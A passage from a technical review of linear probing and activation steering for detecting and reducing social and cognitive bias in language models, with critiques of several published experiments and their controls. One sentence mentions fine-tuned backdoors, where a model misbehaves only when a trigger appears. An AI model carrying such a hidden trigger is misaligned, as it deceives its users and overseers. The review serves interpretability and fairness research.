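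The discriminant detects bias better than the direction (1, 0), but it is a worse choice of bias vector. Steering along it also changes the emotional wording by 0.8 for every unit of bias. Removing it from the activations doesn't fully remove the bias, since a new probe could still classify 59% of the texts correctly. After removing (1, 0), a new linear probe could do no better than chance.

### Filters and patterns

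Brain researchers encountered this problem before language-model researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain processes something. They give the hypothetical case of a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut. In one example, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel with no information about the task as to the informative channel. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the correct label, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone.

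They call the weight vector of a classifier a filter, because it extracts a signal from the data and suppresses everything else. A pattern describes the reverse relationship, how the data change when the signal changes. For a single signal, a filter **w** can be converted into its pattern **a** by multiplying it by the covariance of the data:

**a** ∝ Σ**w**

In the worked example, Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which recovers the true direction exactly. The probe's weight vector and the pattern point in the same direction only in special cases, for instance when the components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With two classes, the pattern is the difference of means, as *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows for image models.

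Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They trained classifiers on top of a vision model to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using photographs that showed every landbird on land and every waterbird on water. To discourage the classifiers from relying on the background, they added a penalty that required a direction representing it. When they used the discriminant as that direction, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. With the difference of means, it exceeded 94% for both.

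Fel and colleagues also varied the direction gradually. They chose the unit vector **v** that maximises

R²(**v**) × V(**v**)^γ

where R² measures how well the activation along **v** predicts the label, V is the variance along **v**, and γ sets how much variance counts. At γ = 0 this gives the discriminant, at γ = 1 the difference of means, and as γ grows the direction approaches the first principal component of the activations. Performance rose quickly from γ = 0, stayed level between 1 and 2, and then fell. For the nonlinear classifier, a value near 1.5 was about 1.5 points better than the difference of means. So the difference of means is a good choice but not a uniquely correct one, at least in this vision model.

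The difference of means still includes any other average difference between the two sets of text, such as more emotional wording in one of them, and no covariance matrix can remove it.

### How far the directions agree in practice

Herbster and colleagues compared the logistic and difference-of-means directions at every layer of two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. For compassion, they had each model answer 50 emotionally difficult prompts, once with instructions to be compassionate and once with instructions to be dismissive. For honesty, 50 scenarios gave the model a mistake to own up to or conceal. The average cosine similarities across layers were:

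| Trait | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

In three of the four pairs, the two directions are nearly interchangeable. In the fourth, they are about as far apart as the two directions in the worked example. Herbster and colleagues point out that Qwen's honest and dishonest activations overlap more, so the classifier's direction has to differ from the difference of means to separate them. They suggest that logistic regression may work better in such cases. That is reasonable for detection, but the bird experiment suggests that a direction chosen for detection can be a poor one for an intervention.

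Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found much lower agreement in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems from 25 tasks step by step. They then copied the activation at each reasoning token into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether that answer was correct. They trained probes to predict this outcome from the activation. The median cosine between the probe's weight vector and its pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The pattern and the difference of means had a cosine of 0.99, as the theory of filters and patterns predicts.

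The traits and models differ, but the amount of data may explain much of the gap. With a very strong penalty α, logistic regression gives

**w** ≈ (**μ**₊ − **μ**₋) / 4α

for classes of equal size, which is the difference of means up to scale. The probe departs from it only as the data give it enough evidence about the covariance to cancel noise. Herbster and colleagues fitted their probes to 100 averaged replies in thousands of dimensions, too few to learn much about the covariance. Mehrafarin and Konstas had thousands of individual activations for each task. The high agreement for compassion may therefore partly reflect a small contrast set, and might fall if the set were larger.

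### From an accurate probe to a direction the model uses

Dubey takes the success of simple probes as a sign that the model represents bias in a relatively straightforward way. Inferring from a probe's accuracy that the model also uses the probe's direction goes a step further and requires five premises.

1. The probe classifies new examples accurately.
2. It does so by detecting the bias, not something that accompanies bias in the contrast set.
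3. The activations already contain the information in linear form, so the probe reads it off and does not piece it together from other clues.
4. The probe direction is the direction along which the activations change with the bias.
5. Later layers respond to that direction when the model produces its output.

Held-out accuracy directly supports only the first claim. The difference between filters and patterns undermines the fourth claim, although converting the weight vector into its pattern can fix this problem.

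**Confounded labels.** Dubey's example of a biased statement makes a sweeping claim about a social group in harsh words, while the neutral example describes one engineer and one problem. If the other examples are similar, a probe could score well by detecting generalisations about groups, whether or not they are biased. An accuracy of 83% as early as layer 5 would be consistent with a probe that relies mostly on individual words. Neutral statements about groups, such as "Most nurses in this country are women", would be a harder test.

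Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured the effect of such confounds in their image classifier. They trained an ordinary probe, such as one for horses, and collected 50 images without horses that it wrongly labelled as horses. They then trained a second probe to recognise these mistakes. Its training data contained no horses labelled as horses, but across the 148 concepts, these second probes still detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The researchers conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations, such as the surroundings in which a horse usually appears.

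The experiment may overstate the problem. The second probe was trained on images chosen because they lay far along the first probe's direction. Even if that direction were exactly right, some images would lie far along it by chance, and a probe trained on them would partly recover it. Still, the result shows that a probe can reach an accuracy in the seventies without a single correct example of the concept.

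Careful pairing reduces confounding. In the honesty scenarios of Herbster and colleagues, the instructions for honest and dishonest replies differ only in a closing request to report truthfully or to deflect. The replies can still differ in ways other than honesty, such as tone.

A probe with thousands of weights might learn the task itself, by picking up which words tend to go with which label, even if the model has no representation of bias. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher fits the same kind of probe to meaningless labels and subtracts its score from the real probe's score to get a measure called selectivity.

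Mehrafarin and Konstas needed to control for position because activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. They kept all activations from each question together in either the training or the test data, then fitted two kinds of control probe. For the first, they gave each position a fixed random label, which a probe can predict only by identifying the position. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position.

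| Average AUC over 25 tasks | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Random label for each position | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Position was readable, then, but it explains only part of the probes' success.

Dubey reports no control task. Shuffling the labels would probably not have cast doubt on the results, because a probe fitted to shuffled labels would usually score between 35% and 65% on 42 statements, and the lowest reported accuracy is 83%. A more demanding control would give each social group a random label, so that all statements about women, for example, counted as "biased" and all statements about older people as "neutral". If a probe could learn these labels as easily as the real ones, its success on the real ones would be little evidence that it detects bias.

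A probe that has found the behaviour itself should also work on examples from a different source. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on the other 24 tasks, and the probes beat chance in 587 of 600 combinations for both models. But the average AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.66 for Llama and from 0.80 to 0.63 for Qwen, so the probes kept less than half of their advantage over guessing. They transferred better between tasks that require the same type of reasoning. The equivalent test for social bias would be to train a probe on statements about gender and test it on statements about religion. Dubey trained probes on all the categories together, so their accuracy does not show whether GPT-2 has one direction for prejudice or several.

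None of these checks tests the fifth premise, that the model uses the information the probe finds. The bird classifiers of Fel and colleagues show that this premise can fail. In a version of the experiment that also retrained the vision model, some penalties raised accuracy on the worst group from 51.6% to at least 93%, which means the classifier had largely stopped relying on the background. The original probe still predicted the background from the activations almost perfectly.

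Mehrafarin and Konstas found a related gap in language models. Within each task, a single probe could usually predict which activations would lead to a correct answer. But when they averaged the directions for individual questions into one direction per task and turned the model's activations towards it, accuracy stayed at 46% for Llama and fell from 52% to 50% for Qwen. Using a separate direction for each question, built by labelling the activations with the correct answer, raised accuracy to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen.

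Dubey tested the fifth premise by adding the difference-of-means vector to GPT-2 Large while the model generated text, but the evidence is three completions, one of which still includes the claim that women should let the men start.

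## Activation steering as a test and a use of the direction

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text. Researchers use it to test whether a direction affects what the model writes, and also to reduce bias. To be useful as a treatment, steering only has to reduce the bias and leave the model working, but a test also has to show that the effect comes from this particular direction rather than from disturbing the model in general.

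### Adding, removing and scaling

If a bias vector **v** has length 1, **v**·**h** is the component of the activation **h** along it. In a hypothetical example, positive values make female words more likely and negative values make male words more likely. Sentences about a nurse have a component of 4, and sentences about a carpenter −2. The mean of these, 1, is a general tilt towards women, and the distance of 3 from the mean to each value is the stereotyped part. Gadhia and colleagues found both kinds of bias in OLMo's life stories.

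| Intervention | New activation | Nurse | Carpenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **h** | 4 | −2 |
| Addition, α = −1 | **h** + α**v** | 3 | −3 |
| Removal | **h** − (**v**·**h**)**v** | 0 | 0 |
| Scaled correction, λ = −0.5 | **h** + λ(**v**·**h**)**v** | 2 | −1 |

Addition shifts every input by the same amount. Here it removes the tilt but pushes the carpenter further towards the male side, and no value of α brings both occupations to zero. Addition suits a behaviour that is bad in only one direction, such as sycophancy or hostility, but a bias that can point either way needs a correction that depends on the input. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, therefore scale the correction by each input's projection, which multiplies the component by 1 + λ. Setting λ = −1 removes the component, and λ = −2 reverses it, so that a female association becomes an equally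 strong male one.

Cyberey and colleagues tested removal on eight open models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. They asked each model to name the gender in sentences about people with stereotypically male or female traits, and computed

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

for the next word. They also used s in place of human labels to build the vector. They split the prompts into those with s above 0.05, those with s below −0.05 and a neutral group, then compared the first two groups' activations, measured from the neutral average and weighted by s.

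The bias score is the root mean square of s over all sentences. Removing the direction lowered this score in every model, for example from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral Nemo 12B and from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo 2 7B. Using an ordinary difference of means as the direction worked less well in six models, equally well in one and slightly better in one.

This score counts some correct answers as bias. About half the sentences still contained explicitly gendered words, and a model that answers "female" after reading "she" has an s near 1. A score of 0.02 is only possible if Mistral Nemo also stopped favouring the right answer in those sentences. Removal is appropriate where gender should have no influence, but it can also erase gender information given in the text.

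Both removal and scaled correction assume that a component of zero is neutral. When Cyberey and colleagues moved to a task where Qwen-1.8B filled in a missing pronoun, most sentences had a positive component, including many for which the model preferred "he". The correction then did too little for the male-biased sentences. They fixed this by measuring from the average activation **m** on a third of the new sentences:

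**h** + λ(**v**·(**h** − **m**))**v**

With λ = −1.5, more sentences ended up near an even balance between female and male pronouns, and with λ = −2 the biases were a mirror image of the originals. Like the reversals in BERT, the mirror image is good evidence that the direction itself has an effect. A drawback of centring on an average is that removal eliminates the stereotyped differences but keeps any overall bias. In the example above, the average of the nurse and the carpenter is 1, so removal would leave both at 1.

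The choice of layers can matter as much as the formula. In *No Training Wheels*, Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025) removed difference-of-means directions from a classifier that judges gender from photographs of faces and is less accurate for some age groups. Removing the best single vector at every layer raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 74.3% to 79.7%, but removing a separate vector at each layer lowered it to 51.0%.

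### Why a causal test needs other vectors of the same length

Steering can show whether the model uses a direction that a probe has found. If later layers respond to that direction, adding the vector should increase the behaviour, subtracting it should decrease the behaviour, and both effects should grow with steering strength.

Those results are still not enough, because a long vector in almost any direction changes what a model writes. Many bias scores also improve when a model breaks, as they did for the damaged versions of BERT. The comparison therefore has to include other vectors of the same length, so that they disturb the activations equally. A random vector is the simplest choice, but it is an easy control to beat, because later layers may respond weakly to most random directions. A vector built in the same way for another behaviour is a harder test.

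Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used both kinds of control on two tasks unrelated to bias. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The researchers then added a function vector, which is the average output of selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens) on prompts with correct examples.

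They measured how far each vector increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. A score of 1 means the vector increased this preference as much as copying in the activations of a correct prompt at all the remaining layers. Within each model, all the vectors in the table have the same length.

| Vector added | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
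| Function vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Correct minus shuffled activation, same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Correct minus shuffled activation, average of other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Random | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Llama responded selectively, with a score of 0.824 for the task's own vector and scores from −0.316 to 0.085 for the comparison directions. Qwen did not respond selectively. Its three structured comparison directions scored 0.612 to 0.665, against 0.544 for the task's own vector, with overlapping confidence intervals. Two of those three directions carry information about the task, so their high scores are unsurprising, but the most effective one came from a different task. Qwen would also have looked selective if the only comparison had been a random vector.

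The average of correct minus shuffled activations is a difference of means, the usual estimate that requires no training. It worked about as well as the function vector in Qwen but had almost no effect in Llama. Shih and colleagues chose the layer and steering strength to suit the function vector, so a difference of means might work in Llama at a different layer or strength. Still, the result shows that two reasonable estimates for the same task can have very different effects.

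A separate problem is that the function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between correct and shuffled activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Scaled down to that size, they scored 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. Copying the whole activation from a correct prompt at that one layer did no better. Steering therefore changed the answer without recreating the state the model reaches when it does the task normally.

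In another experiment, Shih and colleagues found a direction that a model does use. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to track a puzzle's state after each move and write down the intermediate states. They then changed the internal value of one state without changing the written text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time. Edits of the same rank in random or perpendicular subspaces had this effect only about 2% of the time.

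Herbster and colleagues measure steering strength in units of the gap between biased and neutral text along the direction, which is the natural unit for a bias vector. An effect at a strength of about one gap suggests that the model normally relies on the direction. An effect that appears only at dozens of times that strength shows that the vector can change the output, which may be enough for treating the bias. Shih and colleagues studied one effective setting in each model, so it is unclear how often bias vectors work only at such high strengths.

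### CogBias, from contrast pairs to controls

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, went through the whole procedure with two large models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They studied four families of bias:

- judgment, such as an estimate that shifts towards an irrelevant number
- information processing, such as preferring whichever of two answers comes first
- social bias, meaning a definite answer about a person when the text doesn't support one
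- response bias, such as choosing the first option in an opinion survey

Both models were biased toward the first survey option, choosing it about 77% of the time, compared with the 37% expected by chance. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, Llama's preference depended on the order in 56% of cases and Qwen's in 66%.

In their first contrast set, Huang and colleagues paired a prompt that triggers a bias with the same prompt plus an instruction to think carefully. Linear probes distinguished the two with over 99% accuracy, even at the first layer, where the model has hardly processed the text. The researchers concluded that the probes were detecting the instruction, so they rewrote the pairs to include guidance of equal length in both prompts. For social bias, the guidance in one prompt is that demographic information is a useful cue about people, and in the other that it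 does not reliably predict what an individual is like.

Huang and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt in all 80 layers, using 214 to 3,000 pairs per family. The new probes averaged 97.8% accuracy, with 93.9% for social bias and at least 98% for the other families. They take this to confirm that the models represent the biases linearly. But the two prompts in each pair still differ in a fixed piece of wording, which a probe could detect. For judgment biases, accuracy averaged 99.8% over all 80 layers, so no layer can have scored below about 85%. By the researchers' own criterion, such high accuracy in the earliest layers suggests that a probe is detecting surface wording. The labels also record which guidance the prompt contained, not whether the model went on to give a biased answer.

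For steering, they computed the difference of means, scaled it to length 1 and subtracted α times the result at every token. The probes were generally most accurate around layer 40, but steering worked best between layers 0 and 15. After trying 31 strengths from 0 to 3 at three layers in each model, they report that steering reduced bias by 26–32%.

They also measured steering's effect on scores in 25 tests of medicine, reasoning, general knowledge and other abilities, but mostly at much lower strengths than those that reduced bias most. Llama's largest reductions in bias needed an α of 1.6 to 3.0, whereas its ability tests used 0.1. The table gives the effects on both bias and ability at the strengths used in the ability tests.

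| Family | Llama α | Bias reduction | Ability (points) | Qwen α | Bias reduction | Ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 0.1 | 6.2% | +0.1 | 2.2 | 13.5% | −19.0 |
| Information processing | 0.1 | 4.7% | +0.3 | 1.8 | 12.8% | −10.8 |
| Social | 0.1 | 8.7% | −0.9 | 0.1 | 14.3% | −0.3 |
| Response | 0.1 | 7.1% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 15.1% | −1.1 |

So the versions of Llama shown to keep their abilities had a reduction in bias of 5–9%, not the 26–32% reported elsewhere. In a preliminary check with ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at α = 0.5 and to zero at α = 1. If the same happens at the layers in the main experiment, the versions of Llama with the least bias could not answer such questions at all.

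The controls are even more damaging. At α = 1.5, Huang and colleagues compared each learned vector with 100 random vectors of the same length. Averaged over the four families and two models, the learned vectors lowered the bias score by 0.120 and the random ones by 0.113. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and random vectors did slightly better in three cases. Perpendicular vectors gave the same result. The researchers acknowledge that these results could reflect a general disturbance of the model, but they write that the learned vectors "consistently" did better, which is inconsistent with their own figures.

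Steering Qwen's judgment and information-processing biases required the maximum strength of 3 at layer 0, while its social and response biases required only 0.3 to 0.4 at layer 10. Llama required 1.6 to 3.0 for all four. Activations are usually much smaller in the first layers, so a strength of 3 changes them much more relative to their size, which may explain why Qwen lost so much ability.

Huang and colleagues also report that the Llama and Qwen vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01, even though bias fell along similar curves as α increased. They suggest that the models share a functional organisation. A cosine of 0.01 is the chance level for models of this size, and there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates. Similar curves would also be expected if any sufficiently strong disturbance lowers the score.

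### Steering compared with fine-tuning for fairness

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) compared steering with other ways to reduce social bias in Mistral 7B. They built their vectors from BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. In a typical question, a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old had a meeting, and the model has to identify who forgot about it. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Half of the questions are like this one, and the other half include the answer in the text.

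For each of eight kinds of bias, such as age or race, the researchers wrote 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in the letter of the chosen answer. They took the first principal component of the activation differences and added it at layers 13 and 14, with a strength tuned on separate questions. They compared this steering with a prompt asking for fair answers and with LoRA fine-tuning on the same BBQ data.

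This fine-tuning trains the model to be fair, so the comparison is of steering with ordinary debiasing by fine-tuning rather than with a negated bias vector like that of Shirafuji and colleagues.

| Percentage or score | Unmodified | Prompt | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, age | 40.5 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 67.3 |
| BBQ, average of 8 biases | 52.1 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias, average of 6 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
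| StereoSet, average of 3 | 70.6 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| MMLU | 50.7 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

CLEAR-Bias uses adversarial prompts to provoke stereotyped answers. The StereoSet score is higher when a model's answers are coherent and less stereotyped. Steering did better than fine-tuning on seven of the eight BBQ biases and five of the six in CLEAR-Bias, but fine-tuning did better in all three StereoSet comparisons. The steering vector for religion lowered the StereoSet religion score from 87.6 in the unmodified model to 83.5.

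Fine-tuning may be capable of much better than this result. MMLU questions have four options, so a score of 27.3% is barely above guessing, and a competently fine-tuned model would not normally lose nearly all its ability on a general exam. Siddique and colleagues attribute the low score to overfitting. They tuned the layer and strength of the steering vectors but describe only one fine-tuning configuration.

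The steering vector may have raised accuracy on BBQ without changing the model's stereotypes, by making the model favour "can't answer", which is the correct answer in the ambiguous half. This would be consistent with the average gain of only one point on StereoSet, where the model compares sentences and has no such option. The published comparison includes neither separate accuracies for the two halves of BBQ nor a random vector of equal length, either of which would help to test this explanation.

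### Steering only when a probe detects bias

Always adding a steering vector also changes answers that were already fine. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by applying a probe to the activation at the last token of the prompt, at a layer between 13 and 15. The method adds a difference-of-means vector, which points from biased to unbiased answers, only if the probe gives a probability of bias above one half.

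They computed the vector from 110 pairs of BBQ prompts and tested six models. The table shows BBQ accuracy for three of these models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Unmodified | Always steered | Steered when the probe detects bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |

In Llama-3-8B, constant steering reduced the bias score on ambiguous questions from 13.6 to 0.7 but also lowered accuracy by almost nine points. The unbiased prompts in the contrast pairs end with the option "Not enough information", so the vector probably pushes the model toward that option even when the text contains the answer. With the switch, the bias score fell to 1.5 and accuracy rose by 19 points.

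These gains on BBQ are probably inflated. Li and colleagues trained the probe on four fifths of a set that included all 58,492 BBQ questions, then tested the full method on the same benchmark. The results on other data are more informative. On UNQOVER, a set of deliberately underspecified questions, Llama-3-8B improved from 20.8% to 58.0%. On CrowS-Pairs, which only compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, the preference for stereotypes fell by just 0.4 to 1.5 points across the six models. As with Mistral, the vector helped far more with questions that call for "can't tell" than with the underlying preference for stereotyped sentences.

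Free writing also improved somewhat. GPT-4 rated the models' continuations for stereotyping on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average rating fell in all six models, by 0.2 to 6.1 points.

Performance on general tests hardly changed. Llama-3-8B scored 68.37% on MMLU before and 68.34% after, and its results on two sets of school science questions were identical. This is probably because the switch almost never activated. Its training data included 10,266 MMLU examples, so it would have learned to stay off for exam questions. That is useful in practice, but it means these tests provide little evidence of how an active steering vector affects a model's abilities.

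### Reducing one bias can worsen another

Chand and colleagues tested whether targeting one bias also changes others. In ten models, they targeted gender, race, religion and profession in turn and measured all four biases on StereoSet after each intervention. Two of their methods remove a bias direction from the activations, one at the next-to-last layer and the other at the last five layers. A third method edits the weights, and a fourth adds an instruction to the prompt.

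Across all four methods, the score that combines coherence and fairness improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of cases. For the other biases, it worsened significantly in 31.5% of cases. Targeting race, for example, lowered the average score for race by 1.7 points and the score for profession by 3.2.

The two removal methods often failed even to reduce the preference for stereotypes that they targeted. They succeeded in 35% and 42.5% of runs, while an intervention that moved the score at random would succeed about half the time. One likely reason is that their directions represent social groups rather than stereotypes about those groups. Chand and colleagues also computed each direction from the final layer but applied it at earlier layers, where the same concept may have a different direction.

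Side effects of this kind could mean that the bias vector also captures other attributes. If the vectors for gender and religion have a cosine similarity of c, moving an activation by m along the gender vector also moves it by cm along the religion vector. The contrast set might cause this overlap, for instance if its sentences about women mention religion more often. The model might also represent the two together because they occur together in its training text, in which case a better contrast set would not separate them.

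But a vector that captures only one bias can still have side effects. Later layers may combine gender and religion even if their directions are perpendicular at the edited layer. The combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, as seven of the ten did, so the side effects may reflect general damage. The religion results are noisy because they rest on only 78 examples.

In CogBias, a vector for one family of bias lowered the bias score by 0.14 on that family and by 0.13 on the others. The reductions on the other families were helpful, but they raise the same doubt about the vector's purity. Random vectors had similar effects, so these results don't show that the families share a general bias direction.

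To find the cause, one could subtract the gender vector's component along the religion vector, restore the gender vector's original length and steer again. If gender bias still falls but religion scores are no longer harmed, the overlap between the vectors caused the harm. If the harm remains, and a random vector of the same length does not cause it, the two biases are probably connected in the later layers.

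## Converting between steering vectors and weight changes

Steering vectors and weight changes can be compared directly by converting one into the other. A steering vector converts exactly into a weight change, but a fine-tuned model converts only approximately into a steering vector, because a single vector cannot represent changes that depend on the input.

### Steering as a change to the bias parameter

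Adding α**v** to a layer's output W**h** + **b** at every token is equivalent to replacing **b** with **b** + α**v**. Llama models have no bias parameters in the layers that write to the residual stream, but one can add them, because a missing bias is the same as a bias of zero. The equivalence holds only if every token gets the same vector at the same strength, so it doesn't apply to FairSteer, which steers only when a probe detects bias.

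A constant offset can be absorbed into the bias parameter but not into the matrix W, which always sends a zero input to zero. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", which is correct only if "weights" excludes the bias.

A steering vector is therefore a task vector with almost every entry set to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changes 4,096 bias values out of about eight billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model changes only the other parameters, so its task vector is exactly perpendicular in weight space to any steering vector, even one with nearly the same effect. A meaningful comparison requires measuring how each changes the activations.

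Removing a direction changes W instead. Glass and colleagues show that subtracting the component along **v** from the output W**h** is the same as replacing W with W − **vv**ᵀW. The residual stream is a sum of many layers' outputs, so removing **v** from it completely requires this edit in every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings.

More generally, suppose an intervention replaces an activation **x** with M**x** + **c**, for a fixed matrix M and vector **c**. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, fold it into the layer by replacing W with MW and **b** with M**b** + **c**. This covers all the steering formulas from the previous section, where **m** is the average activation:

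| Intervention on the layer's output | Change to W | Change to the bias parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | none | α**v** |
| Removal | −**vv**ᵀW | −**vv**ᵀ**b** |
| Scaled correction | λ**vv**ᵀW | λ**vv**ᵀ**b** |
| Scaled correction around **m** | λ**vv**ᵀW | λ**vv**ᵀ(**b** − **m**) |

Zhu and Khalili also work out which probes lead to interventions that can be folded into the weights. A linear probe's score rises fastest along its weight vector, whatever the activation, so steering with it adds a constant vector. They propose a quadratic probe with the score **x**ᵀQ**x** + **w**·**x** + c, which rises fastest along 2Q**x** + **w**. This direction varies linearly with the activation, so the intervention can still be folded into the weights. They prove that no smooth score more complicated than a quadratic has this property.

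If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, the best quadratic probe steers along

Σ₊⁻¹(**μ**₊ − **x**) − Σ₋⁻¹(**μ**₋ − **x**)

where **μ**₊ and **μ**₋ are the class averages and Σ₊ and Σ₋ the class covariances. The two terms pull the activation towards one average and push it away from the other. When the covariances are equal, **x** cancels and the constant linear discriminant remains. The quadratic version can adapt to each input, but it also inherits the discriminant's weakness as a steering direction.

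### What a weight change can do that a constant cannot

Correcting a stereotype requires a shift that depends on the input, like the scaled correction that moved both the nurse and the carpenter towards zero. Written as a weight change, that correction is a rank-one ΔW, so every shift it makes lies along a single line. A higher-rank ΔW could also shift activations in one direction for sentences about gender and in another for sentences about religion.

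The later layers are nonlinear, though, so a constant shift in one layer can affect some inputs more than others. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs 0 until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. Adding 1 to an input of 0.5 raises the output from 0 to 0.5, but adding 1 to an input of −2 leaves the output at 0.

Constant shifts appear to account for a surprising amount of what fine-tuning does. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied models that generalise far beyond their fine-tuning data, and found that in many cases LoRA had essentially added a constant steering vector. This was true even of a backdoor, where a model learns to misbehave only when a trigger appears, even though that would seem to require a change that depends on the input.

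Another test is to train only constants. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning and froze all the original weights. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on the same kind of problem.

| Model | Original | Fully fine-tuned | One vector per layer | LoRA |
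|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 85.4% |

The vectors recover most of the improvement. LoRA does not always close the remaining gap to full fine-tuning. When Sinii and colleagues trained and tested Llama 3.1 8B on the harder MATH problems, the vectors fell 5.3 points short of full fine-tuning and LoRA fell 3.1 points short. They nevertheless write that LoRA always closes the gap, which they attribute to its finer control over what enters the residual stream.

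These vectors were trained by gradient descent, so they show what constant vectors can do, not how well an average of activations estimates them. The result may also apply only to skills the model already has. For a bias, the equivalent would be a general tilt towards one gender, which a constant vector could plausibly produce, though a wider spread between occupations is harder to produce this way.

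### Where in a block steering best imitates training

Each layer of a transformer, also called a block, has an attention step followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare steering at different points in the block with fine-tuning the MLP. In most current models, the MLP computes

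W_d(φ(W_g**h**) ⊙ W_u**h**)

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. For small changes, shifting the input **h** has an effect of the same form as changing W_g or W_u. Changing W_d adds a further term, ΔW_d times the vector in the outer brackets, which steering before the MLP does not reproduce. Steering after the MLP can.

They then argue for steering even later, after the whole block. In the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the block's output, so an adjustment computed from the MLP alone misses much of what fine-tuning can change.

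This last step makes no difference for a constant vector. The block's output is the sum of the MLP's output and everything already in the stream, so adding **v** to either gives the same total. The step does matter for most of what Adila and colleagues call steering, in which a small trained network computes a different adjustment for each activation. They also trained single constant vectors, which on average scored 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning in four models. On ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists, Qwen 3 4B scored 11.8 points below full fine-tuning with constant vectors and 3.1 points below with the input-dependent adjustment.

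The match between steering and training is also only a first-order result, so it may fail for steering vectors as large as the function vectors in the previous section.

### How preference and competence change with strength

Xu and colleagues write fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as versions of one formula:

(W + m₁ΔW)**h** + (**b** + m₂Δ**b**)

Steering sets ΔW to zero, LoRA sets Δ**b** to zero, and full fine-tuning can use both. The multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of each method, so the effects can be compared at different strengths.

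For each prompt, they take two matched answers, one that shows a trait and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference measures which answer the model favours, and utility, their measure of competence, how likely it is to give either. A hypothetical case shows why both are necessary:

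| | P₊ (biased) | P₋ (unbiased) | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.10 | −3.18 |
| Moderate steering | 0.01 | 0.03 | −1.10 | −3.18 |
| Excessive steering | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | −1.10 | −7.82 |

The second steered model has almost stopped giving either answer, but it looks as unbiased as the first if we compare the answers only with each other, as CrowS-Pairs does. Utility is a narrow measure of competence, because a model that switched to an equally sensible third answer would also score worse.

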